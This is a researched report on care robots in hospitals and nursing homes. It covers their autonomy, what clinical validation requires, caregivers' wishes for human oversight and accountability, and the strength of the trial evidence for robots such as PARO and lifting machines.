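# Human oversight and accountability for care robots without clinical validation

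## Care robots, autonomy and clinical validation

A care robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and physically or socially assists patients, older or disabled people, or their caregivers. The term covers a wheeled machine that carries blood samples down a hospital corridor, a motorised platform that moves a patient between beds, and a tabletop device that chats with someone who lives alone. Hospitals and nursing homes already use such machines, often without trials showing that they are safe and beneficial. Many caregivers, paid and unpaid, want people to stay in control of the robots and someone to be accountable for any harm. Whether human control and accountability can make up for missing trials depends on what a robot does, how much of it the robot does alone, and what counts as evidence.

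### What the machines do

*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) divides healthcare robots into surgical, assistive and service robots. Surgical robots are a separate subject. For the other two types, a robot's task is a more practical guide than its category.

Delivery robots have gone furthest into everyday use. Moxi, a mobile robot that can handle objects, takes medicines, lab samples and supplies around American hospitals. When Serve Robotics (2026) announced in January that it would buy Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, it reported nearly 100 of the robots in more than 25 hospital facilities and over 1.25 million completed deliveries. Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out a second version in August. These company figures count deliveries and don't measure whether patients fared any better.

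Lifting and transferring people is harder. The ALTA Platform automates lateral transfers, so one staff member can move a patient between flat surfaces such as a bed and an imaging table. Its maker, Able Innovations (2026), named Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts as the first US hospital to adopt it, in March. Robots that pick a person up in their arms have had less success. Japan's RIBA and Robear never got beyond prototypes, according to *护工不是人* by the Chinese technology commentator 脑极体 (2026).

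Fixed sensors are far more common than robots with bodies for monitoring vital signs and other changes in a resident's condition. In *Living with a robot at home*, Hung, Case and colleagues (2026) mention a study that tested NAO, a small humanoid robot, for health monitoring and exercise with older people in the Netherlands. The robot had trouble with their dialects. In Japan, 66.7% of residential care facilities use a bed sensor every day and only 9.1% use a transfer aid every day, although transfer aids attract larger subsidies, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), an article in a small French outlet.

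HAL, an exoskeleton from the Japanese company Cyberdyne, assists movement and is worn by older patients for rehabilitation training. Newer designs were shown in Seoul in September 2026, though this is not evidence that they are in routine use. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes one of them, a compact indoor robot that steadies a patient on the way to the bathroom and can cross a 100-millimetre step.

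The last group offers conversation and company. Lovot is a Japanese robot about 50 centimetres tall that hums, rolls up to people and remembers up to a hundred faces. It cannot fetch a glass of water, open a door or give anyone a pill. Danish and Swedish care facilities have been trialling 22 of them since August 2025, according to *Nähe auf Knopfdruck* in the Austrian magazine trend.

Most care in 2026 is still given without robots. The Korean Women's Development Institute found digital care technology, a category that includes robots, in 11.0% of residential care facilities and 3.3% of home-care agencies, according to the journalist 황 in *돌봄로봇 도입률 낮은데…현장 "다지털 돌봄서비스 필요*. Fukuoka prefecture in Japan found a higher figure in autumn 2025. In 福岡県's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, 18.6% of 1,386 care providers said they used care robots, and another 8.9% had partly introduced them. Only about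 one in six providers replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to answer. Such counts also depend on whether surveyors class bed sensors as robots. 脑极体 does, but a sensor that only monitors doesn't meet the definition above.

### From steering to acting alone

Autonomy is how much a robot does without a person deciding or approving each act. At the low end of the scale, a person steers the robot, but may do so from miles away. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers placed 20 Double telepresence robots, essentially video screens on wheels, in five Canadian care homes. Relatives of residents with dementia could start a call and drive the robot from wherever they were. Hung and colleagues note that the relatives needed no help from staff.

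Further along the scale, the robot proposes an action and a person approves it. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the home of Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room, asks Marquis whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video if he says yes. The patient himself gives the approval. The robot also prompts him to wash when he enters the bathroom, and nobody approves that prompt. The same robot can therefore have different levels of autonomy for different functions.

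The most autonomous robots act alone. Diligent Robotics states that Moxi's safety and navigation software runs on the robot itself, so it can complete a delivery even where the hospital's Wi-Fi fails. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch called for healthcare robotics to have agreed automation levels similar to the car industry's, largely to make it clearer who is legally responsible when people and machines share a task.

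Lifting robots reached high autonomy only recently, and only in a laboratory. In November 2026, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot with no human intervention. Japanese humanoids had moved real people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver helped, for example by lifting the legs or adjusting for the person's height. The new robot, AIREC, learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and a score steers it toward the better ones. The team then replayed the learned movements on the real robot "open-loop", meaning that it did not correct for what the mannequin did. Because autonomy measures only how little people intervene, a highly autonomous robot may still cope badly with the unexpected.

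A care robot's autonomy in conversation needs a separate scale from its autonomy in movement. In *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) reviewed care robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Developers mostly add the model as a conversational layer to an existing robot, such as NAO or the humanoid Pepper, and leave its movement controls largely unchanged. Such a robot can talk with a resident about her childhood without anyone approving what it says, yet be unable to help her out of a chair. When a model directs physical help, as in some feeding robots, it typically turns a spoken request into one of a limited set of functions. The reviewers found no system that continuously perceives its surroundings, infers how the person is doing and carries out new physical behaviour in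 response.

A care robot that converses freely can do harm without moving, for example by giving a confident wrong answer about medication. Some developers instruct the model to give no medical advice, and some restrict it to information that a hospital has approved.

Human oversight means that a person can understand, approve, stop or correct what the robot does. It is clinical oversight when that person has clinical training and professional duties toward the patient, as a nurse or physiotherapist does. A daughter driving a Double telepresence robot provides human oversight but not clinical oversight. Both kinds need a plan for when something goes wrong, but Qiu and colleagues found that few studies systematically report how robots fail or how caregivers and clinicians should step in when a robot is uncertain.

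### What clinical validation means

Clinical validation is evidence from use with the intended patients, in the intended setting, that a system is safe and achieves its stated benefit. For a transfer robot in a nursing home, the evidence would have to come from frail residents in ordinary rooms with the usual staff, and show the promised benefit, perhaps fewer resident falls or caregiver back injuries. Other kinds of evidence are easier to get and are easily mistaken for validation.

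An engineering test shows that a machine can do what its designers intended. AIREC illustrates the limits of such tests, which its developers describe openly. Their mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms. In simulation, the control programs handled bodies of 11 to 33 kilograms and random shoves that imitated sudden movements by the patient. On the real robot, the same replayed movement sometimes worked and sometimes failed. To hold a 50-kilogram person, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, and AIREC's are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, but Miller and colleagues regard safety as the more fundamental barrier, because a typical neural network comes with no guarantee that a small change in the situation will not cause an unsafe movement.

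Even if a care robot passed a demanding engineering test, nobody would yet know how a resident with dementia reacts when it reaches under her back, or how repeated lifts affect thin skin. We can only learn this by using the robot with such residents.

User satisfaction is a separate measure. Qiu and colleagues describe a social robot in a geriatric day-care unit whose score on a standard usability questionnaire rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 after its developers refined it and added a language model. Misunderstandings also became less common. These gains matter because people must be able to use a robot to benefit from it. But usability is a proximal outcome, an early measure whose improvement may or may not lead to better health or care. Most of the evidence in the review is of this type, with few measured changes in disease or in people's ability to manage for themselves.

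Regulatory clearance is a legal decision that a company may sell a product for a stated use. The amount of clinical evidence behind it varies with the product's legal class, and some care robots never go through medical clearance. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch describe healthcare robots as moving between medical-device law and non-medical norms, such as the ISO standard for personal care robots.

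### Responsibility, accountability and liability

If a resident slips to the floor while being moved by a transfer robot, responsibility lies with whoever had the task or duty that went wrong, perhaps the care assistant who should have checked the resident's position or the engineer who should have tested the latest update. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and face consequences for it. The manager of the home may have this duty to the family even if she was off duty at the time. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for the harm, and it can fall on a company whose staff did nothing blameworthy. One person may have all three of these or none. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

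Many parties are involved with a care robot. The manufacturer builds it and states its intended purpose, the use for which it sells the product. A separate software supplier may provide the model that interprets speech or plans movements, and may change that model after the sale. The care provider buys the robot, trains the staff and sets the shifts. Paid caregivers work beside it. The robot physically handles the patient, whose family may have agreed to its use or may operate it at home. The regulator decides what companies may sell, and under what conditions.

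脑极体 lists hardware defects, faulty algorithms, bad training data, software updates, poor coordination between person and machine, operator mistakes and wrong settings as possible causes of an accident, and argues that this variety makes it hard to divide fault, especially in private homes. Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI writes in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?* that care workers and family caregivers will be the ones who deploy these systems and witness the harms.

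### Why care providers are in a hurry

Populations are ageing faster than the care workforce is growing. China had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, 23% of its population, according to official figures in 人民網日本語版's *高齢者介護の現場に進出する「サイバー介護士」* (2026). In Japan, a record 29.6% of people are 65 or older, according to government data in 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026).

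Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022, according to the health ministry's June 2026 briefing (厚生労働省, *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について*). Adding up the prefectures' own estimates, the ministry gives a need for 2.4 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040. Meeting the 2026 figure would take 250,000 more workers in four years, but 凤凰网 reports that the workforce shrank by about 29,000 in 2023 and grew by just 487 in 2024.

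*2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026), a survey for Japan's Welfare and Medical Service Agency, found that 64.0% of special nursing homes were short of staff. That was 5 points lower than a year earlier, but the average shortfall had grown by 1.9 people to 5.5. A short-staffed home has a strong reason to buy a transfer robot before anyone has validated it, and fewer people to supervise the robot.

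To illustrate what is at stake in such a purchase, suppose, with invented numbers, that a nursing home has 40 residents who each need four robot-assisted transfers from bed to chair a day. That makes 160 transfers a day, or 58,400 a year if every resident is there all year.

Some evidence supports the choice of task. In a Korean survey of 115 nursing-home workers, moving and transferring people ranked as the heaviest part of the job, at 72.3 points out of 100, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Caregivers in Japan lift patients about 40 times a day on average, 凤凰网 reports. At that rate, the example home's 160 transfers are a full day's lifting for four caregivers.

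## What caregivers ask for and why

Anyone who lifts people 40 times a day has good reason to want a machine that shares the work. Caregivers in several countries have told researchers they would welcome one, as long as a person stays in charge of it. The role they want that person to play depends on the robot and on what they fear it might do.

### Ratings of four robots

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, compared caregivers' opinions of four kinds of robot. They recruited 298 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All reported professional experience in health care or some other tie to the sector, so some may never have provided hands-on care. Of these, 152 lived in the United States, and 146 lived in Mexico or Chile and answered in Spanish. Participants saw the robots in random order. For each one, they read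 a short description, watched a video, rated the robot on seven-point scales, and could answer three open questions about why they would accept or reject it, what risks they saw, and which ethical issues developers should consider.

The videos showed TUG, which delivers supplies around hospitals; Robear, the Japanese lifting prototype; Florence, which measures vital signs; and an exoskeleton that helps patients walk. Londoño and colleagues report these mean scores, where 7 is the most favourable:

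| Robot's task | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Usefulness at work, US | Usefulness at work, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 | 5.04 | 5.39 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Helping patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.68 | 5.15 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 | 5.00 | 5.45 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
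| Assisting with mobility | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.83 | 5.28 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

All four robots scored well above the midpoint of 4 overall. The bed robot scored lowest among the Americans, who also disagreed about it more than about any other robot. In Mexico and Chile, it scored almost the same as the monitoring robot. Across both groups, respondents rated the bed robot about 0.3 points less useful at work than the delivery and monitoring robots. On a separate scale for how ethical the robot's behaviour seemed, the bed and monitoring robots both scored about a third of a point below the exoskeleton.

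Physical contact alone doesn't explain caregivers' wariness, because the exoskeleton touches patients all the time. Londoño and colleagues suggest that people see an exoskeleton as supporting the patient's own movement and a lifting robot as doing the job itself.

These differences are small. Depending on the scale, the kind of robot accounted for 0.3% to 1.6% of the variation in scores, and the country group for 0.5% to 4.9%. The survey does not show that caregivers reject lifting robots.

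The scores on intention to use are harder to interpret. Respondents in Mexico and Chile liked the robots more than the Americans did but were less inclined to use them. The questions covered the next 12 or 24 months, so someone whose hospital could never afford a robot would sensibly give a low score whatever they thought of it. Respondents in Mexico and Chile often mentioned cost in their written answers.

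The descriptions given to respondents may also have raised the scores by presenting benefits as facts. Respondents read that monitoring robots improve accuracy and reduce human error, and that lifting robots help to prevent injuries, but the descriptions cited no trials. The ratings therefore reflect how caregivers regard a robot that works as described.

### Reasons for wanting a person in charge

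In their written answers, respondents asked for oversight most often when discussing the monitoring and delivery robots. They generally liked both, but said that their use should stay under human and clinical oversight. They worried more about fully autonomous systems "lacking human validation and accountability", as Londoño and colleagues put it.

"Human validation" here seems to mean that a person checks what the robot has measured or done. A nurse who retakes a patient's blood pressure by hand checks one reading, which does not clinically validate the robot. A few respondents did ask for more general evidence. One wanted delivery robots to be thoroughly tested so that they would not delay or misdeliver medicines, and another thought hospitals should try out monitoring robots on different groups of patients to see whom they suit.

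Respondents most feared a malfunction in the robot that puts patients to bed. "I would only be afraid of it hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning," one wrote. Others expected the same kind of machine to spare nurses' backs, so they saw it as exchanging one physical risk for another. Another respondent pointed out that someone would have to watch the robot throughout each transfer and could not do other work in the meantime.

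Staff elsewhere have asked for a way to stop the robot. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries, six of which mentioned an emergency shut-off button as a safeguard. In dementia care, a button can also cause problems. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026) drew on focus groups and interviews about a robot that would recognise and respond to emotions. The Dutch professionals who took part wanted a shut-off button, but they warned that a robot that suddenly went dead could confuse residents, and suggested that it should announce that it was going to sleep.

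Respondents in the 2026 survey worried less about accidents with monitoring robots than about what the robots would fail to detect. One wrote that staff who came to rely on a robot might overlook "critical clinical cues that call for human judgment". A nurse who takes a pulse also sees the patient's colour, hears her breathing and can ask why she hasn't eaten her lunch. In one of the studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, nursing staff made a similar point about a robotic shower. Washing a resident lets them check for changes such as skin breakdown, and they would lose that chance with a robot that only washes. The Dutch professionals worried about a resident choking while a robot fed her.

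Concerns about staff losing skills also came up mainly in relation to monitoring. One respondent predicted that the robots would make trainees and nurses "lazier", because schools might stop teaching them to take vital signs. When people discussed the exoskeleton, they talked about the abilities it could restore to patients and rarely mentioned staff losing skills.

*Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with four older members of the public and four British professionals who had done research in care homes. The professionals feared that robots would lead people to undervalue care work and accept a lower standard of it. They thought a skilled carer can tell how a resident who doesn't speak is feeling, and they doubted that sensors could do as well.

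Respondents feared losing human contact mostly in tasks that look routine. Taking vital signs gives patients a chance to talk, and for some, a delivery may too. The British professionals said the same of mealtimes, when a carer can build rapport and see how someone is doing. But patients don't always want human contact. Some respondents in the 2026 survey thought that a machine's help with getting into bed or walking could be more dignified, because the patient would feel less exposed than with a person. Residents with intellectual disabilities in the Dutch study liked the idea of a robot that wouldn't judge them the way they felt support workers did.

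Respondents raised questions about blame for the bed, delivery and mobility robots. "Who takes the blame?" asked one, imagining a robot that brought the wrong drugs to the wrong room. Another asked whether the manufacturer, the hospital, the therapist or the programmer would be to blame if an exoskeleton hurt a child, and wanted this settled before anyone used it. Americans wrote about accountability and safety more often than respondents in Mexico and Chile, who wrote more about adapting robots to the patient and preserving relationships.

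The British professionals said that care home owners and managers are legally responsible when something goes wrong, but often have little or no background in care. The people answerable for a robot may therefore be poorly placed to choose one. Respondents also saw that blame can be hard to assign in these cases, but had no theory of why.

"Oversight" thus covers several requests that a care provider would have to meet in different ways. Caregivers who fear a bad lift want someone close enough to stop the machine. Those who fear missed signs want someone with clinical training who sees the patient as well as the readings. To keep their skills, staff must go on doing some of the work by hand, even on days when the robot could do all of it. To make blame clear, the parties must agree beforehand who will answer for what, but nobody has to be in the room. If the example home hired a technician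 to watch transfers over video and halt the robot when a lift went wrong, that might reassure the respondent who feared a fall, but it wouldn't help the one who feared missed symptoms.

### Who decides, in other countries

In the Dutch study, Harmsen and colleagues spoke to 32 care professionals, 14 family caregivers, four people with dementia and seven people with intellectual disabilities. Many of the professionals would gladly let a robot log tasks and turn speech into written reports, but they considered interpreting the reports their own job. They disagreed about whether the robot should step in by itself when a resident became distressed. Some saw a benefit if it kept its response simple and calming, while one feared that it would shock clients who needed a person close by.

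All the Dutch groups expected that professionals would have to verify what the robot did, and they listed this as a disadvantage. They wanted these checks but knew that checks take time and that a robot bought to relieve staff could become one more thing to look after. The British professionals said that a sensor may be redundant if staff have to assess a resident themselves before they can trust its data.

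Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, questioned 23 people connected with one Swiss nursing home, including residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives. They asked about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk with them to the session. The participants disagreed over who should overrule whom. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". The relative was talking about a resident who refuses to go, and meant that the resident should decide, not that staff should control the robot.

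Everyone in the Swiss study agreed that a refusal should stand, but caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to tell them so that they could step in. They also wanted alerts when the robot could not find a resident or detected that one was unwell. Residents wanted to be free to walk back from therapy alone. One caregiver objected that safety comes first for residents who cannot judge the danger. An alert can therefore protect a resident but also feel to her like surveillance. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should ask for her consent before passing on health information.

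Trainum and colleagues found the same disagreement in their review. In two studies, nursing staff argued that they, not the older people, should have ultimate control of the robot, mainly for safety. In three others, staff stressed the residents' autonomy and dignity. A law or contract that simply required "human control" of a care robot would not specify which human should have control.

Studies from Hungary and Israel show that family caregivers disagree more widely than professionals do. Vágvölgyi, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 unpaid caregivers in Hungary for *Informal Caregivers' Thoughts on the Design, Functioning and Acceptability of Assistive Robots*. All 18 would use a robot in the home of the person they cared for. Seventeen would let it support someone standing up or walking, 14 would let it give medicines and 11 would let it give injections.

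Even in this group, only half would let a robot do the shopping or help with paperwork, and one caregiver remarked, "I don't want a robot to think for me." Caregivers rated safety the most important feature, at 3.9 out of 4. Some suggested other features that they called very important, including an error message when the robot fails and a daily report of its self-checks. These two features would help caregivers notice faults and know when to take over.

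In contrast, *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (AboJabel and Abo-Rass, 2025) reports that 18 of the 20 Arab Muslims interviewed, each of whom was looking after an older parent, opposed using a robot for any part of that care, even for a few hours. Oversight would not have changed their minds. If the children could not manage, they preferred a paid caregiver or a nursing home, because a human being would be there. They feared malfunctions, such as a wrong dose of medicine, and worried that children who relied on a robot would visit less. Their main reason was moral. Their parents had raised them, and they saw handing a parent over to a machine as abandonment.

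The contrast is hard to explain by the caregivers' circumstances. The Hungarians gave an average of 31.5 hours of care a week and the Israelis 27. The people they cared for were 76 and 77 years old on average. Thirteen of the 18 Hungarians had never encountered a robot, and most of the Israelis had never heard that robots could help care for older people. The Israelis' idea of filial duty, which AboJabel and Abo-Rass connect with Islam and Arab family values, probably accounts for much of the difference.

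The methods may also explain some of the difference. The Hungarians marked each task on a list as acceptable or not. The Israelis heard a story about three adult children who use a robot to help care for their mother, a 70-year-old widow living alone, and such a story can lead listeners to judge the children. Rehabilitation doctors interviewed the Hungarians, whose relatives were patients at the same group of centres, so turning down an offer of help may have felt awkward. Neither sample is large enough to represent its country.

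### Are caregivers protecting their jobs?

Staff might ask for oversight because it keeps them employed. Nursing staff in three of the 15 studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed feared that robots would take their jobs, and Dutch participants thought that such fears could delay a robot's introduction.

Job loss was among the least mentioned concerns in the 2026 survey, well behind safety and workload. Respondents raised it about the delivery and monitoring robots, and everyone who did saw it as a bad thing. The British professionals also worried about jobs, but they worried more that robots would devalue the work. People whose main aim was to keep robots out would hardly have given them overall scores between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 7.

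Fear for jobs cannot explain unpaid caregivers' objections to robots, because they have no wage to lose. The Israeli daughters and sons opposed robots more strongly than any group of employees in these studies and, like paid staff, cited malfunction and loss of human contact. Several Hungarian caregivers favoured robots in general but still wanted a person to feed the patient, because feeding calls for personal contact.

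Job fears may still matter more than the survey suggests. Londoño and colleagues asked about risks and ethical concerns, and a nurse might not think of her salary as an ethical concern, or might prefer to talk about patients. The common request that robots "support rather than replace" caregivers could come from concern for jobs or for patients. The published results also don't link each person's comments to their scores, so they don't show whether the people who asked for oversight were the ones who rated the robots highly. Even if a nurse's warning that a shower robot will miss a pressure sore comes from fear for her job, she may be right.

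### How far to trust the answers

Almost none of these people had worked with the robot they were judging. Participants in the 2026 survey watched short videos, including one of a robot that never went into service. The robot in the Dutch study does not exist yet, and the one in the Israeli study was a character in a story. Trainum and colleagues excluded studies of robots that were already in use or fully developed, so their review covers expectations. Five of the 15 studies included a demonstration with a prototype, though, and in the Swiss study a few residents watched a real robot act out parts of the task.

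Expectations of robots can be wrong in either direction. It's easy to picture a robot dropping somebody and much harder to picture two years of transfers without incident. A video, however, shows a robot working well, with no flat battery or blocked corridor. Among the Dutch, at least, experience with robots didn't remove the wish for human checks. Fourteen of the 24 professionals in the dementia groups had some experience with robots, but professionals still reserved interpretation for themselves and expected to need time before they trusted the robot's judgement.

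Sampling is a second weakness. All 15 studies in the review used convenience samples, meaning whoever was available, and eight had fewer than ten nursing staff. Some of the Dutch professionals came from the advisory panel of SARA Robotics, a company that makes care robots. People who sign up for online research are probably more at ease with technology than the average care assistant. These last two biases would tend to make answers more favorable to robots, but respondents still asked for oversight.

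The wording of the questions pushed the other way, toward reporting concerns, because people who are asked whether they see risks will usually think of one. Londoño and colleagues use words instead of counts to describe how often a theme came up, so we know that respondents "consistently" stressed oversight but not whether that means 60 of them or 200. We can be fairly confident that the concern is widespread among caregivers who have thought about robots for half an hour. It is much less clear how strongly they feel it or what they would give up for oversight.

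### What attitudes can establish

Studies of attitudes are good evidence about what caregivers will accept, which affects whether a robot is useful. If the staff of the example home don't believe their robot's readings, they will repeat the measurements, and the home will have paid for a machine that saves no time. If they are afraid of the lifting robot, they may not use it.

Caregivers also know about hazards that an engineer may never have seen. Washing doubles as a skin check, a resident may choke at lunch, and someone on the way to therapy may stop halfway and say she feels dizzy. Each of these could go into a trial plan as a hypothesis, but it takes a trial to find out how often a robot misses a sore or fails to steady someone who is falling.

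A survey cannot estimate how dangerous a robot is. The example home makes 58,400 transfers a year. To take two invented rates, a robot that dropped one resident in every 10,000 transfers would cause about six falls a year there, while a robot that dropped one in a million would cause about one fall in 17 years. Respondents who watched a two-minute video of either robot could not tell the two apart, so both could score 5.46.

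We also can't tell from caregivers' attitudes how much oversight is enough. None of these researchers asked caregivers to choose between, say, a thoroughly tested robot that works alone and an untested one with a nurse beside it, so we don't know whether caregivers want oversight because the evidence is missing or would want it anyway. A questionnaire can't measure whether a person standing by prevents harm, which depends on what that person notices and how fast they can act.

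Caregivers' reasons suggest that better evidence would satisfy only part of what they ask for. A good trial could show that a lifting robot drops fewer residents than care assistants do, which should ease the fear of malfunction. A trial of a monitoring robot could check whether staff who use it miss more symptoms. But many caregivers value human contact for its own sake, and a robot with an excellent safety record would still replace some of it. Blame would also remain a concern, because even a very safe robot will eventually hurt someone, and the family will want to know who is responsible.

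## What has been tested and what an adequate test would take

Developers normally run cheaper tests of a care robot before a full trial. They test the machine on the bench, ask caregivers to use it in a mock care room, and then try it with a few of the intended patients. After that it makes sense to compare the robot with ordinary care, though even a good comparison leaves some questions to answer in the years after release.

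### On the bench and in the mock care room

In a bench test, engineers check a machine against something they can measure. *Hip Lift Transfer Assistive System for Reducing Burden on Caregiver's Waist* (2021) describes a laboratory test of the load on caregivers' lower backs when they used a lifting device with a rising seat. In one mode, the load met a safety standard for all but one caregiver, whom the team then tested again in more detail.

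Bench tests are cheap to repeat, and engineers can stage failures that nobody would stage with a resident, such as a power cut in mid-lift. Their weakness is that the stand-in cannot react as a patient might. For example, the 15-kilogram mannequin that the humanoid robot AIREC lifted could not grab the bed rail in fright.

Simulated-use tests bring in real caregivers. In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, Jung, Jeong and Kwon (2024) asked 22 Korean caregivers, most of them nursing assistants, to do four tasks with and without commercial assistive devices. The caregivers worked on human models instead of patients because of COVID-19. The transfer device was an electric mobile lift, which many people would not call a robot.

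With the devices, caregivers' back muscle effort during a transfer fell from 44% of their maximum to 12%, and they reported less pain. But the transfer took 14.7 minutes instead of 4.5, feeding took nearly twice as long, and toileting took more than twice as long.

At that speed, the example home's 160 daily transfers would take an extra 27 staff hours a day. Caregivers got faster with each attempt, so the increase would probably be smaller in practice, but a single visit isn't enough to tell how much smaller.

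Kong, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of a Lift-Assist Device*, also measured less muscle activity when ten working caregivers used a lifting device. Both teams studied the caregiver's body. Tests with a human model can't show whether the lift hurts a patient, or whether a patient would tolerate a transfer that takes three times as long.

### Small studies with patients

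In a feasibility study, researchers try a robot with a few of the intended patients, in the place where they would use it, to learn whether people can and will use it and what goes wrong. Much of the research on robots that run on foundation models has not gone beyond this stage, and some has not reached it. Qiu and colleagues found that many studies lasted a single session. The longer ones included four weeks of well-being coaching and five weeks of cognitive exercises, still short compared with the years over which dementia develops.

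Robots were often tested on people other than those they are meant to help. Developers tested a feeding robot on adults without disabilities, guidance for physical care on young adults, and cognitive exercises on healthy older people. Some teams building systems for dementia tested them on invented personas or left people with dementia out. This matters most where the disability is the source of the danger, because someone with good muscle control can lean away from a badly aimed spoon, while a person who needs a feeding robot may be unable to.

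In other studies, a hidden person did part of what the robot seemed to do alone, which researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" setup. This is a sensible way to try out an idea before building it, but the results come from a robot with a human operator, and the robot that buyers get may not have one.

In a geriatric day-care unit, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 and its acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30. Both comparisons are between an earlier version of the robot and a later one, so they can't show whether patients were better off than they would have been with no robot.

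Qiu and colleagues single out a different study for reporting its failures openly. In 47% of the logged cases, the system's confidence in its estimate of what the user wanted was too low, so it gave a safe stock reply. Few teams publish this figure, so it is hard to judge whether 47% is unusually bad. Few report near misses or how often the robot had to call for a person.

Older social robots have spent more time in real homes. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies, each with 1 to 220 participants, in which the robot stayed for between two days and four years. Poor performance caused problems in 23 of them. For example, robots misheard people, lost their connection or could not find their way around. Users often lost interest once they knew what the robot could do, so a single session tends to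 measure interest when it is highest.

*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) describes five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who lived with a small talking robot for 18 months. They were satisfied with it, and four wanted to keep it, but their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve. For people whose condition tends to worsen, stable scores could be a success. Even a study this long can't show whether the robot helped, though, without a comparison group of similar people who had no robot.

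### Companion robots against ordinary care

A controlled trial includes a comparison group, and assigning participants at random is the best way to make the groups alike. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 participants. All the robots were social robots, such as the robotic seal PARO and the humanoid NAO. The patients included older people with dementia and children with autism.

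Kim and Jeon pooled the results for seven outcomes. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, so that they could combine different questionnaires. On that scale, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. Across six trials with 650 people, robots reduced neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and anxiety in dementia, by 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). For the other six outcomes, including depression, quality of life and cognitive function, the average effects favoured the robots but could be due to chance.

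Even the one positive result is fragile. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, the result stopped being statistically significant in five of the six cases. In one of those five trials, the table and the abstract disagree about whether symptoms went up or down. Three of the six trials contributed only a score for agitation or anxiety, and Kim and Jeon also used those scores in their separate analysis of agitation, which found no significant effect. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from −0.42, meaning that residents would get worse, to 1.30.

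None of the 34 reports had a low risk of bias, partly because researchers can't hide from a resident that she is holding a robot. Half had 62 participants or fewer, and only four had more than 200, three of them from a single Australian trial. In most, measurement ended within 16 weeks. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use.

That trial's design also makes it one of the most informative. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) recruited 415 residents with dementia in 28 care facilities and randomly assigned each facility to give its residents either the PARO seal, a PARO with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.

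In video recordings, residents with the working robot showed slightly more pleasure and slightly less agitation than those with usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off seal, but mood and agitation did not differ significantly between these two groups. Staff ratings of agitation on a standard questionnaire were similar across all three groups.

Without the switched-off seal as a comparison, readers would naturally have credited the robotics with the whole improvement. The comparison also matters for cost, since PARO is priced at around $6,000 and most other animal-like robots at $100 to $150, according to Karaosmanoglu and colleagues.

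Later researchers haven't always included an untreated group. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) compared sessions once a week with sessions three times a week in six Japanese group homes, but had no untreated group, on the grounds that many studies already supported PARO. Given what Kim and Jeon found, that was premature. The trial can show whether three sessions a week work better than one, but not whether either works better than no sessions.

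The most encouraging results are for loneliness. *Wired for companionship* (2025) pooled 19 studies and found a reduction of 0.59 standard deviations, but only eight of those studies had a control group. The pooled reduction in those eight was larger but much less certain, with an interval ranging from almost no benefit to a very large one.

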